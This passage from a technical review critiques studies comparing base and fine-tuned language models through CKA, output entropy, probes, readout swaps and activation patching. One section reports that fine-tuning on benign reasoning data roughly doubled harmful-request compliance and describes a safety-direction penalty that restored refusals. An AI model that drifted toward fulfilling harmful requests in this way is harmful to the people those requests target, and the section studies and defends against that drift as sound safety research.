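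For five pairs of base and tuned models, the average CKA between layers at the same depth ranged from 0.941 to 0.991 on BBQ prompts about gender, race, religion and nationality. Averages over all pairs of layers were lower, at 0.85 to 0.91, as expected, because they include layers at different depths.

Jeong and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of the base model's biased answers that the tuned model replaces with "Unknown". However, they calculate their reported percentages out of all questions, including those the base model had already answered "Unknown", which understates the change. They also report how many biased answers stayed the same, so the rate can be calculated as defined. The table combines the four topics.

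| Base model | Same-layer CKA with tuned version | Flips, share of all ambiguous questions (per cent) | Flips, share of biased answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 22 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.973 | 40 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 52 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 65 | 95 |

Tuning replaced nearly all of Gemma 2 9B's biased answers, yet CKA is still 0.94. CKA does seem to reflect some of the change, because across the five pairs it is lower whenever the flip rate is higher. If the two were unrelated, this exact reverse order would occur only once in 120 times. The evidence is still weak because there are so few pairs, and the scores for LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B differ by less than 0.001. Heavier tuning may also lower CKA and raise the flip rate independently.

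The scale of the scores is more misleading than their order. Flip rates from 11 to 95 per cent all correspond to CKA scores between 0.99 and 0.94. As angles between Gram matrices, these two scores are about 8 and 20 degrees, which look much less alike.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that "tuning alters surface decoding behavior while leaving most hidden representations intact". They infer this from the scores and did not test it directly. An average over layers can hide a large change near the output. For example, if 36 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers scored 0.99 and the last six scored 0.65, the average would still be 0.94. The audit reports more drift in later layers than in early or middle ones, particularly in Gemma models. The results therefore fit either a change in the last few layers or a change in the readout, and only an intervention such as a readout swap can separate the two.

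The audit also suggests that tuning suppresses stereotyped associations instead of removing them. Several models that had avoided stereotypes on BBQ showed them again on UnQover, a test with two plausible answers and no "Unknown" option. GPT-4o mini, for example, often chose "Unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover's gender questions. CKA adds little evidence, because a stereotype could disappear from a low-variance direction without lowering the score much.

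These figures do not show how certain the models were. The audit records which answer a model gave, and a model can choose "Unknown" with a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

### Different models on the same reasoning problems

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, compares models from eight families. Most were trained separately, unlike base and tuned versions of one model, which share a starting point. The main analysis covers 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two models of about 70 billion parameters serve as a check on scale. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Usama and Chang used CKA to compare the models' hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the models generated an answer.

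The main scores are averages over the 91 possible pairs of the 14 models, but they cover different layers and problems:

| What the score covers | CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before correctness becomes decodable | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Middle layers, problems that the pair answered differently | 0.951 |
| Middle layers, problems that the pair answered the same way | 0.906 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 |
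| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 |

For the first two rows, Usama and Chang trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model at the layer where the probe first did better than chance. In 89 of the 91 pairs, CKA was more than 0.40 higher before the split than after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but produce an answer in different ways.

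That reading fits the drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 but not another result in the paper. When layers are grouped by depth alone, CKA is 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. It is hard to see how the deep layers can score 0.917 if most layers after the split score about 0.274. The drop may therefore depend heavily on where the probe places the split in each model, and the split does not necessarily mark the start of a separate stage of computation.

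The next two rows compare groups of problems within each pair of models. Usama and Chang divided the problems by whether the pair's answers matched and computed CKA separately on each group. In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on the problems with different answers. It was highest, at 0.959, where both models were wrong, compared with 0.897 where both were right. These results do not show that models which often disagree have more similar hidden states than models which often agree.

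Two models can represent a set of problems very similarly and still answer every one of them differently. It is less clear whether disagreement itself goes with higher similarity, because the problems the models answer differently can be of different kinds from those they answer the same way. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question often coincide, but a wrong answer in arithmetic can be any number, so mathematics may make up more of the problems with different answers. The mix of subjects in a test set affects CKA.

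CKA was also higher on hard problems (0.897 on those that at most four of the 14 models solved) than on easy ones (0.830 on those that at least ten solved). In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The difference was almost zero for common sense, so the overall result comes mostly from the science and misconception questions.

Usama and Chang suggest that attention explains the pattern, though their evidence is only a correlation. In six models, attention was spread more evenly over the prompt on harder problems, which could reduce the differences between models. Usama and Chang also measured this spread as an entropy, but it describes how a model weights the words it has read, not how certain it is of its answer.

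### What the untrained networks change

Untrained versions of the models scored 0.864, while the trained models scored only 0.612. The overlap of nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Because the untrained models scored nearly as high, the trained models' score of 0.875 in the layers before the split is little evidence that they learned to represent problems in the same way. A stricter comparison would use the untrained score for those layers alone.

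*Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the untrained score to the shared transformer design and says that training then makes the models less similar. Small samples may also raise this score, because the paper gives the standard CKA formula rather than the debiased one. With 2,048 neurons, pure noise would score about 0.72 on 800 problems and 0.91 on 200. The bias is probably smaller in trained models, whose variance often lies in a few directions, so it could raise the untrained score more than the trained one.

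There are 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, few enough that noise alone can produce high scores. The two groups are close in size, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their scores. The result also held for random subsets with half as many problems. But the absolute values of 0.897 and 0.830 mean little without a debiased estimate.

At the embedding layer, which turns each token into its starting vector, CKA was 0.000. The paper attributes this to the models' different vocabularies, but the standard formula rarely gives exactly zero for unrelated data. A simpler possible explanation is that every prompt ends with the same token. That token's embedding would then be identical for all 800 problems, and centring would reduce it to zero, leaving nothing to compare.

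Usama and Chang also tested whether models use their shared information. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66 per cent of the time on another model, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions such probes use changed 1.5 per cent of predictions in one test and 5.5 per cent in a larger one. Usama and Chang infer that shared information about correctness hardly affects the answers. But the probe was weak, so the removed directions may contain only a small part of the models' information about their own correctness.

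### How much variety tuning removes

Tuning can change a model's answers without changing its confidence, so its effect on entropy must be measured separately. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B 200 questions about common misconceptions and sampled ten answers to each question from each model. A program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups. Ten answers in ten groups give log 10, or 2.30 nats. Seven answers in one group and three in separate groups give 0.94 nats, and ten in one group give 0.

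The average semantic entropy was 2.16 nats for the base model and 0.83 for the tuned one. The ten answers formed 9.3 groups on average before tuning and 3.6 after. All ten fell into a single group on 1 per cent of questions for the base model and 28.5 per cent for the tuned model.

Semantic entropy measures the spread over distinct answers, and output entropy measures the spread over the next token, so either can be high while the other is low. A model may divide its probability among several words at every step and still give answers with the same meaning each time. Or it may put nearly all its probability on one word at most steps but divide it at a single step that determines the whole answer.

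Semantic entropy also depends heavily on answer length. Liu limited the answers in this comparison to 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, the tuned model's semantic entropy was 0.68 with that limit but 1.93 with a limit of 200 tokens, probably because longer answers share less of their wording. The semantic entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats, so the base model's could be at most 0.37 higher on these questions at the longer limit. Most of the drop from 2.16 to 0.83 is therefore specific to short answers, at least with this way of grouping them.

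Liu also measured next-token entropy in three versions of Mistral-7B. One was the base model, and another had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Next-token entropy (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
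|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.175 | 2.170 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 2.024 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.776 | 1.897 |

The next-token figures cover only the ten most probable tokens at each position, so the true values are higher. Liu argues that preference optimisation collapses the variety of answers while preserving most of the uncertainty about individual tokens. The averages for this model do not fit that description well, because next-token entropy fell by 34 per cent over the whole process and semantic entropy by only 13 per cent. The share of questions with a single group of answers rose from 0 to 4 per cent.

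Tuning often reduces a model's entropy, but the size of the loss also depends on how developers tune it. Liu repeated the sampling with Llama-3.1-8B and the Tulu 3 models that other researchers built from it. Semantic entropy was 2.21 nats in the base model and 2.17 after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

In the next-token measurements, each version generated its own answer, so the three models had different input from the second token onwards. Aphale and Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* by measuring entropy at the start of the answer, when every version has only the same prompt as input. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at several stages. After one pass through the data, the average entropy on 40 test prompts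 was 0.227 nats. After 5.8 passes it was 0.120, and the share of sampled programs that worked had risen from 15 to 19 per cent.

This design would suit a comparison with CKA because the hidden states at that position come from the same inputs and lead directly to those probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning and entropy

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often lowers entropy too. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy fell sharply on mathematical prompts and fell less on unrelated ones.

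The model's probabilities also became less useful for identifying its mistakes. Before training, the model usually gave its correct answers a higher probability than its wrong ones. Training raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them.

Changing one setting can reverse the fall in entropy. To keep training stable, the method stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion, which is 20 per cent by default. A token with a probability of 0.80 can then rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so the limit mostly holds back rare tokens that turned out to be useful. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28 per cent, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing.

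In another run, an entropy bonus kept entropy close to its initial level, and final accuracy on a set of competition problems was higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. Better results therefore did not require lower entropy. A single setting can lead two models with the same starting point and training problems to very different entropies.

The higher limit does not always help. Aphale and Liu also used the 28 per cent limit when they continued training their programming models with reinforcement learning, and entropy still fell. The lowest next-token entropy among five prompts dropped from 0.078 to 0.049 nats in the model with one pass of fine-tuning, and from 0.018 to 0.004 in the model with 5.8 passes. The gap between the two models grew from about fourfold to twelvefold. The model that produced the most working programs before reinforcement learning had the worst results afterwards.

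### Reinforcement learning and hidden states

Reinforcement learning can greatly reduce entropy but may leave hidden states largely unchanged. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They chose models from the two methods with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

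These are CKNNA scores, which count only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. They can't be compared with the 0.94 for Gemma 2 9B, which is ordinary CKA computed on different inputs. The contrast within the study is still large, and it shows that models can be equally accurate on a task when their hidden states have changed by very different amounts.

Greater representational similarity accompanied greater functional similarity here. At a given accuracy, models trained with reinforcement learning had a smaller KL divergence from the original model than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and their earlier abilities were damaged less. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples, to which it already assigned fairly high probability. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it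 towards answers it would almost never have given.

They also tested which measurement best predicts the loss of earlier abilities, using a small network trained on digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96 per cent of the variation in this loss, while the distance between the old and new hidden states explained 52 to 55 per cent. Unlike CKA, this distance is sensitive to rotation and scale, so the result does not show how well CKA would have predicted the loss.

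Reinforcement learning may make a model more certain while preserving its hidden states, but combining these findings with those of Jin and colleagues does not establish this. The two studies used different models and training data, and the similarity scores come from encyclopaedia text, while the largest drop in entropy was on mathematics. Testing the idea would require measuring similarity and entropy on the same model and the same prompts.

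### Change concentrated on harmful prompts

The choice of prompts matters even more when training affects one kind of request in particular. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. None of the examples was harmful, but the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests about twice as often as before.

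| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (per cent) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Accuracy on safety questions (per cent) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Accuracy on graduate-level science (per cent) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 |

To find where the models had changed, Zhu and colleagues computed a CKA distance between the original and fine-tuned model at each layer, once on harmful prompts and once on harmless ones. They divided the distance on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones. In the 3B model, this ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19.

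If distance is defined as 1 minus CKA, a layer with a CKA of 0.98 on harmless prompts would have a CKA of about 0.955 on harmful ones at a ratio of 2.27. A score computed on ordinary prompts would miss more than half of the change on harmful prompts, where it matters most. Adding a few harmful prompts to a large ordinary test set would hardly help, because a few inputs that behave differently can have little effect on the overall score.

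The ratio could also exceed 1 because harmless instructions may cover a wider range of topics than harmful requests, and obvious differences in topic tend to keep CKA high. But that should affect neighbouring layers in much the same way, and the ratio was only 0.70 to 0.91 in layers 21 to 27 of the 7B model. In these layers, the closest to the output, the hidden states changed more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Comparing only the last layer would therefore have suggested that the change was concentrated on harmless prompts.

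Linear probes showed more clearly what had changed. After fine-tuning, a probe still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy. But a probe for predicting whether the model would refuse did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition.

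This conclusion is too strong, since the fine-tuned models still left at least three quarters of the harmful requests unfulfilled. The training examples contained long passages of reasoning, so whether the fine-tuned model complies may be determined later, while it is writing, and a probe on the prompt would miss this.

Zhu and colleagues defined a safety direction as the average difference between the original model's hidden states for refusals and for compliant answers. In the 7B model, fine-tuning had moved the hidden states for harmful prompts away from refusal in every layer from 15 to 19. In the 3B model, the shifts varied in direction across layers and averaged close to zero, even though this model had the higher CKA ratio. CKA measures how much a representation has changed, but not whether the change made refusal more or less likely.

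Repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along this direction made both models safe again and preserved their gains in reasoning. The original problem did not appear in the 14B version of Qwen2.5, in the Gemma and Ministral models tested, or in the 3B model with a different set of mathematics problems.

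## Whether the output layer explains the difference

When two models have a high CKA at the last hidden layer but different outputs, the readout is sometimes responsible, but this doesn't follow from the score, even if CKA is exactly 1. Jeong and colleagues made this inference when they attributed the effects of instruction tuning to decoding. The reasoning is that only the readout stands between those hidden states and the logits, so if the hidden states are nearly the same and the outputs are not, the readouts must differ.

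### Gaps in the argument

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Attributing the difference to the final layer therefore requires ruling out a relevant difference in the hidden states, and a high CKA does not rule it out. They add that a large difference in outputs should show up in some measure of representational similarity, but that measure need not be CKA.

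Two networks with identical readouts and a CKA of 1 can still produce different outputs, because rotating the hidden states doesn't change CKA but can change the logits. The earlier readout turns the hidden state (2, 1) into logits of (2, 1, 0), with an entropy of 0.83 nats. If every hidden state is rotated by 90 degrees and the readout stays the same, this state becomes (−1, 2) and its logits become (−1, 2, 0). The entropy falls to 0.52 nats, and the predicted class changes from the first to the second. Rescaling all the hidden states by the same factor, or shifting them all by the same vector, can also change the outputs while CKA stays at 1.

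The opposite mistake is to assume that any difference between two readouts explains the difference in their outputs. A difference between readouts may have no effect on the probabilities, for example when the readout rotates with the hidden states or when the same vector is added to every class's weights.

The training method can sometimes rule out the readout as the cause. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to some of them. If a LoRA run adds nothing to the readout and does not train it in any other way, the base and tuned models have the same readout, so any difference in their outputs comes entirely from its inputs. A CKA of 0.99 between the last hidden states of such a pair would only mean that CKA gave little or no weight to the change that caused the outputs to differ.

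Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the readout can change too. In some models, the readout and the input embedding are the same matrix, so training that changes the readout also changes what enters the first layer.

### How a change in the logits divides

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an exact formula for the contributions of the hidden state and the readout. If h is the hidden state and w is the readout's weights for one token, the token's logit is h·w. When both change, the logit changes by

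Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term is the effect of changing only the hidden state, and the second is the effect of changing only the readout. The last term appears only when both change.

That last term can be the whole difference. Let w now stand for the difference between the weights of two classes, so that h·w is the margin by which the first class leads the second. Suppose the hidden state (2, 0) becomes (2, 1), and the readout difference (1, 0) becomes (1, −3). These are the four possible margins:

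| | Old readout (1, 0) | New readout (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old state (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| New state (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |

With two classes, changing both the state and the readout lowers the probability of the first class from 0.88 to 0.27 and raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.58 nats. Changing only one of them leaves the margin at 2, because the old readout gives no weight to the new component of the state, and the new weight in the readout has no effect on the old state.

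The same thing can happen on every input. If each hidden state (x, 0) becomes (x, 1), all the states move by the same vector, so CKA is 1. Swapping only the hidden states or only the output layer leaves every margin at x, but changing both lowers every margin by 3, so neither change alone explains the drop.

One could split the last term equally between the two parts, which is the same as measuring the effect of the state with the average of the two readouts, and the effect of the readout with the average of the two states. In the example, each part would then account for −1.5, but the equal split is a convention, not a finding about the model.

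The terms also depend on the coordinates. Rotating the earlier state (2, 0) and readout difference (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 2) and (0, 1). The margin is still 2, but the three terms are −2, −2 and 4, so two models that behave identically would seem to differ greatly in both the state and the readout. The formula is therefore most useful for models that share a history, such as a base model and its tuned version, or one model at two stages of training. Their coordinates start out the same, though they can still drift apart.

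Because the softmax is nonlinear, a change in entropy is harder to split between the hidden states and the readout than a change in a logit. Suppose the hidden states double and the readout's weights become 2.5 times as large. If the original logits are (2, 1, 0), doubling the hidden states alone lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats, and enlarging the readout alone lowers it to 0.30. Both changes together lower it to 0.04. The separate drops add up to 0.92 nats, more than the actual drop of 0.79. Reporting the entropy for all four combinations of original and changed hidden states and readouts is therefore better than assigning each part a percentage.

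### Six tests, starting with the cheapest

No single test can distinguish all the ways two models with similar hidden states can diverge. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the weights or the logits, and to leave those that need training or interventions for last.

When two models share a history, comparing their readouts takes one subtraction. He and colleagues point out that a model can enlarge a coordinate's learned gain in the final normalisation layer and shrink the matching readout weights in proportion without changing any logit. Multiplying the gain into each readout before comparing removes this ambiguity. Subtracting the average of all the tokens' weights removes the part that the softmax ignores. If the readouts no longer differ after these steps, they cannot explain the difference in entropy, at least in models whose normalisation layers add no bias.

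One test is to divide all of one model's logits by a single temperature T, chosen to bring its predictions as close as possible to the other model's across all inputs. If the KL divergence then almost disappears, the models differ mainly in the scale of their logits. T must be the same for every input, because a temperature fitted to one input can nearly remove the divergence even when the logits differ in more than scale. For example, with the logits (2, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0), a temperature of about 3.7 on the more confident model equalises the entropies and reduces the KL divergence from 0.94 to 0.02 nats.

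Another check is to subtract, for each token, the average difference between the two models' logits over the test inputs. If this closes the entropy gap, one model favours certain tokens by a fixed amount. In the example where every margin fell by 3, this check would find the difference that both swaps missed. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 averages, so they should be estimated on one set of inputs and the models compared on another.

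To test whether the output layer explains the difference, researchers can decode each model's hidden states with both models' readouts and compare the output entropies of the four combinations. If entropy changes mainly with the readout, the readout is the main cause. If it changes mainly with the hidden states despite a high CKA, the hidden states differ in some way that CKA barely detects, perhaps in directions of low variance.

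A linear probe trained on each model's last hidden states can show whether one model has information that the other lacks, or that its own output layer does not use. A probe can find a distinction even if it accounts for very little of the variance.

Patching earlier layers means running both models on the same input, copying one model's hidden states at some layer into the other, and letting the remaining layers finish. In a transformer, the copy has to include the states of every token, because later layers also draw on earlier positions. If the combined model's output entropy changes sharply when the patch moves from one layer to the next, the difference probably arises between those two layers.

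| Test | Difference it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare readouts | A change in the readout | Whether the change affects the output |
| Match temperature | A uniform scale, or a constant that lengthens all states equally before normalisation | Whether the scale comes from the states, the gain or the readout |
| Remove mean shift | A constant shift | Whether it comes from the states or the readout |
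| Swap readouts | A change in the readout alone, or a change in the states that CKA misses | Cases where only the combination matters |
| Train probes | Information in low-variance directions | Whether the model uses the information |
| Patch earlier layers | A difference that arises before the last layer | Which computation in that layer causes it |

All six tests can miss a few unusual inputs if one looks only at averages, so each comparison should also include results for individual inputs.

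### Readout swaps within one model's training

He et al. used readout swaps to compare a model with earlier versions of itself. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies saved throughout training. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When they decoded the same hidden state with the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. Since the hidden state had not changed, the earlier readout was at least partly responsible for the mistake.

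The effect also appeared in ordinary text. On Wikipedia passages in nine languages, using the readout from step 1,000 lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. The readout therefore lagged behind the hidden states early in training. A larger readout can change the loss through temperature alone, which is a good reason to match temperatures before swapping readouts.

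Some swaps depended strongly on the choice of coordinates. On simple questions of subject-verb agreement, the final readout raised the accuracy of the step-1,000 states from 0.800 to 0.925. After He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy was only 0.566. It is hard to say which figure is fairer, because the unrotated result may partly reflect coordinates that drifted during training, while the rotation can remove a real improvement in where the readout's weights point. The improvement in next-token loss is firmer evidence, since a later readout still lowered the loss in every language after the rotation.

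The gain in the normalisation layer can distort a swap just as much. Suppose two models have identical outputs, but the second has a gain five times as large and readout weights a fifth as large. For an input with logits (2, 1, 0), decoding the first model's state with the second's readout gives (0.4, 0.2, 0) and an entropy of 1.09 nats. The reverse swap gives (10, 5, 0) and an entropy of 0.04 nats. The swaps make the models appear to differ greatly in confidence, even though their outputs are identical. Multiplying the gain into each readout before swapping prevents this.

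To test whether the readout's learning speed causes the lag, He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. At a quarter of the usual rate, the hidden states from step 256 did best with the readout from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. At four times the usual rate, each saved version did best with its own readout. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so the readout's learning rate had much more effect on when the model could use its hidden states than on its final loss.

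These experiments show that a readout can be the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about finished models, because the lag was largest in roughly the first one per cent of training. Later, hidden states worked best with their own readout or one from a neighbouring stage. He and colleagues also didn't measure CKA or output entropy, so the results can't show how often a readout explains a difference in confidence between two models with similar hidden states.

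### Information that a model's outputs do not show

Probes revealed an earlier stage that swaps could not. In Pythia-6.9B, by step 512 a probe could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's accuracy in selecting the matching verb form was still at chance, and the best readout that He and colleagues swapped in from other intermediate checkpoints did no better.

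The hidden states, or the states and the readout together, still had to change, so a slow readout is not the whole explanation. If the states had already been in their final form, some later readout should have been able to use them. They contained the information, but in a direction that none of those readouts used for the two verb forms.

A small part of the readout can determine whether a model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. He et al. broke the readout down into directions that each affect a group of tokens, and applied a reconstruction of the final readout to the step-1,000 states. Its accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 0.900. Removing eight selected directions reduced accuracy to 0.487, while keeping only those eight gave 0.938. Removing eight comparable random directions gave 0.931. Two models could therefore agree in almost all the other directions and still choose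 different verbs.

Finished models can also contain information that their answers do not reflect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave instruction-tuned models questions about imaginary worlds where the facts contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, a linear probe recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time in every model, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. The gap did not close as models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

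A probe is a new readout trained for one question, so its success does not show that the model's own readout is at fault. The model's readout has to score every token in the vocabulary, and it depends on earlier layers to supply information in a usable form. Ding and Zhang also took the probed states from whichever layer worked best, so the later layers may have failed to pass the information on. When they decoded those states with the model's own final layers, accuracy was only 50 to 58 per cent.

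In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction that separates a question from its reversed version, such as "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?". Removing it at layer 27 reduced the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the two versions by 96 per cent, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction therefore matters for the output, but pushing a hidden state along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

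Copying a whole hidden state worked better. For 42 questions the model had answered wrongly, Ding and Zhang replaced the state at layer 27 with one from a matching question that agreed with common sense, and 57 per cent of the answers became correct. However, layer 27 is at or next to the end of this model, so the patched model may mostly be giving the answer it would have given to the other question. A patch at an earlier layer would be better evidence about how the model reaches its answer.

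These results all come from within single models. To explain a difference between two models, one would have to train the same probe on both and find that the information is present in both but affects only one model's output.

### Low variety that follows the hidden states

In one kind of text generator, low entropy followed the hidden states rather than the decoder. *ELF* (2026) introduced a language model that starts with random vectors, refines them over many steps and turns them into tokens only at the end. The same network refines and decodes the vectors.

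Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, trained versions of this model on different mixtures of two tasks. The tasks were producing good vectors from noise and decoding slightly damaged vectors into text. Decoding made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps. The version trained only on decoding never learned to produce vectors, and its output was repetitive or empty.

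To test whether the collapsed version's decoder caused the collapse, Du and Ma applied all four decoders to the vectors from all four versions, in two separate training runs. From the collapsed version's vectors, the 20 per cent version's decoder produced text with an entropy of only 0.009 in one run and 0.539 in the other, compared with about 5.1 for the 20 per cent version's own text at the end of training. When the collapsed version's decoder was given the 20 per cent version's vectors, it chose the same token as that version's own decoder about 97 per cent of the time.

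The cause was therefore mostly in the vectors. As Du and Ma acknowledge, the case is extreme, because a network never trained to produce vectors is unlikely to produce varied ones. The entropy also appears to measure the variety of tokens in the generated text, not the spread of each prediction. The "decoder" here is an entire network that processes all the positions together, so this swap replaces far more than a single matrix, which makes it more striking that the variety did not return.

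Other results from the study show why the swapped states must have the normalisation that the decoder requires. Du and Ma passed hidden states from a late layer of T5, the language model whose representations the generator uses, to the decoder, which recovered 79 per cent of the tokens. When they applied T5's final normalisation first, the decoder recovered all of them. When they instead multiplied all the states by one common factor, it recovered only 65 per cent. A mismatch in normalisation could easily be mistaken for a difference in the information that two models' states contain.

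Du and Ma also replaced the decoder with a single matrix and a constant, which chose the same token as the original decoder about 97 per cent of the time. Perplexity still rose from 24.7 to about 26.3. When they restored the original decoder's choices where the two differed, starting with rare tokens improved perplexity more than restoring the same number at random, while starting with the choices the original decoder had been least sure of improved it less than random. Counting disagreements after a readout swap therefore doesn't fully measure how much the readout matters.

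### Surprise and output entropy

A language model's output entropy can change greatly while its output layer stays the same. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on two kinds of text. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without the chat format. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

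Part of this effect depends on which model wrote the text. G. and Lindsey had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it processed every model's answers. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. In models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower than on other models' text, while in models of about 2 billion the difference was close to zero. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such reduction on text written by its instruction-tuned version.

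To look for the cause, they sorted hidden states at layer 21 of 80 into groups by quantities such as the model's uncertainty about the next token or the surprise of the latest token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it), then averaged the states in each group. For each quantity, the averages formed a curve in hidden-state space, running from low values to high ones.

They then compared the curves of the base model on web text with those of the tuned model on its own answers. The main text gives CKA scores of only 0.2 to 0.5, which are hard to reconcile with the appendix, where six of the eight quantities at layer 21 score at least 0.79 and the other two score 0.16 and 0.23. The appendix supports the view that most of the curves kept their shape but pointed in different directions, which CKA ignores.

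These scores differ from an ordinary CKA between two models because each row is an average over many tokens instead of one input, and the text and format differ as well as the model. High scores are also easy to obtain with such curves. If the averages in both models lay on straight lines with the same spacing, CKA would be 1 whatever the directions of the lines. Changing only who had written the answers, in the same model and format, also turned the curves to nearly unrelated directions, so instruction tuning alone does not explain the change of direction.

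The interventions are more informative than the scores. When G. and Lindsey added vectors to the tuned model's hidden states to move them along the curve for uncertainty, over a range of 0.93 nats, the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Moving them along the curve for surprise over a similar range changed the output entropy by roughly as much as the surprise itself. So the hidden states contain a record of the model's uncertainty that has little influence on its output, and a signal of surprise that does influence it.

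A probe could read the uncertainty accurately from the hidden states, but the intervention showed that this signal does not explain the model's confidence. The two interventions covered different layers and used different strengths, so the exact ratio between their effects means little, though the difference is still large.

Surprise probably does not explain the whole difference between base and tuned models. G. and Lindsey also added single tokens to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. More surprising tokens raised it, and the sensitivity was similar in both models. The tuned model differed in the chat format, where its entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The source of that extra drop is unclear.

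Swapping the output layers between the base and tuned versions of this model could test how much of the difference in output entropy comes from the output layer. Both versions can process the same chat answers token by token, so one set of inputs could be used to measure CKA and the output entropy of all four combinations of hidden states and output layers.

### Where a model changes and where it does its work

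Patching every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which layers to patch first. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that the layers whose hidden states changed most are the right place to start. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then compared how much each layer had changed with how much it mattered for the task.

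They measured the importance of each connection between the model's components by estimating how damaged input to that connection would change the model's preference for the correct answer. Keeping the 400 most important connections preserved at least 90 per cent of performance. To check the selection, they replaced the signals on those connections, which harmed performance much more than replacing the signals on 400 random ones.

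The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a limited number of layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the size of a change as weakly related to its causal importance.

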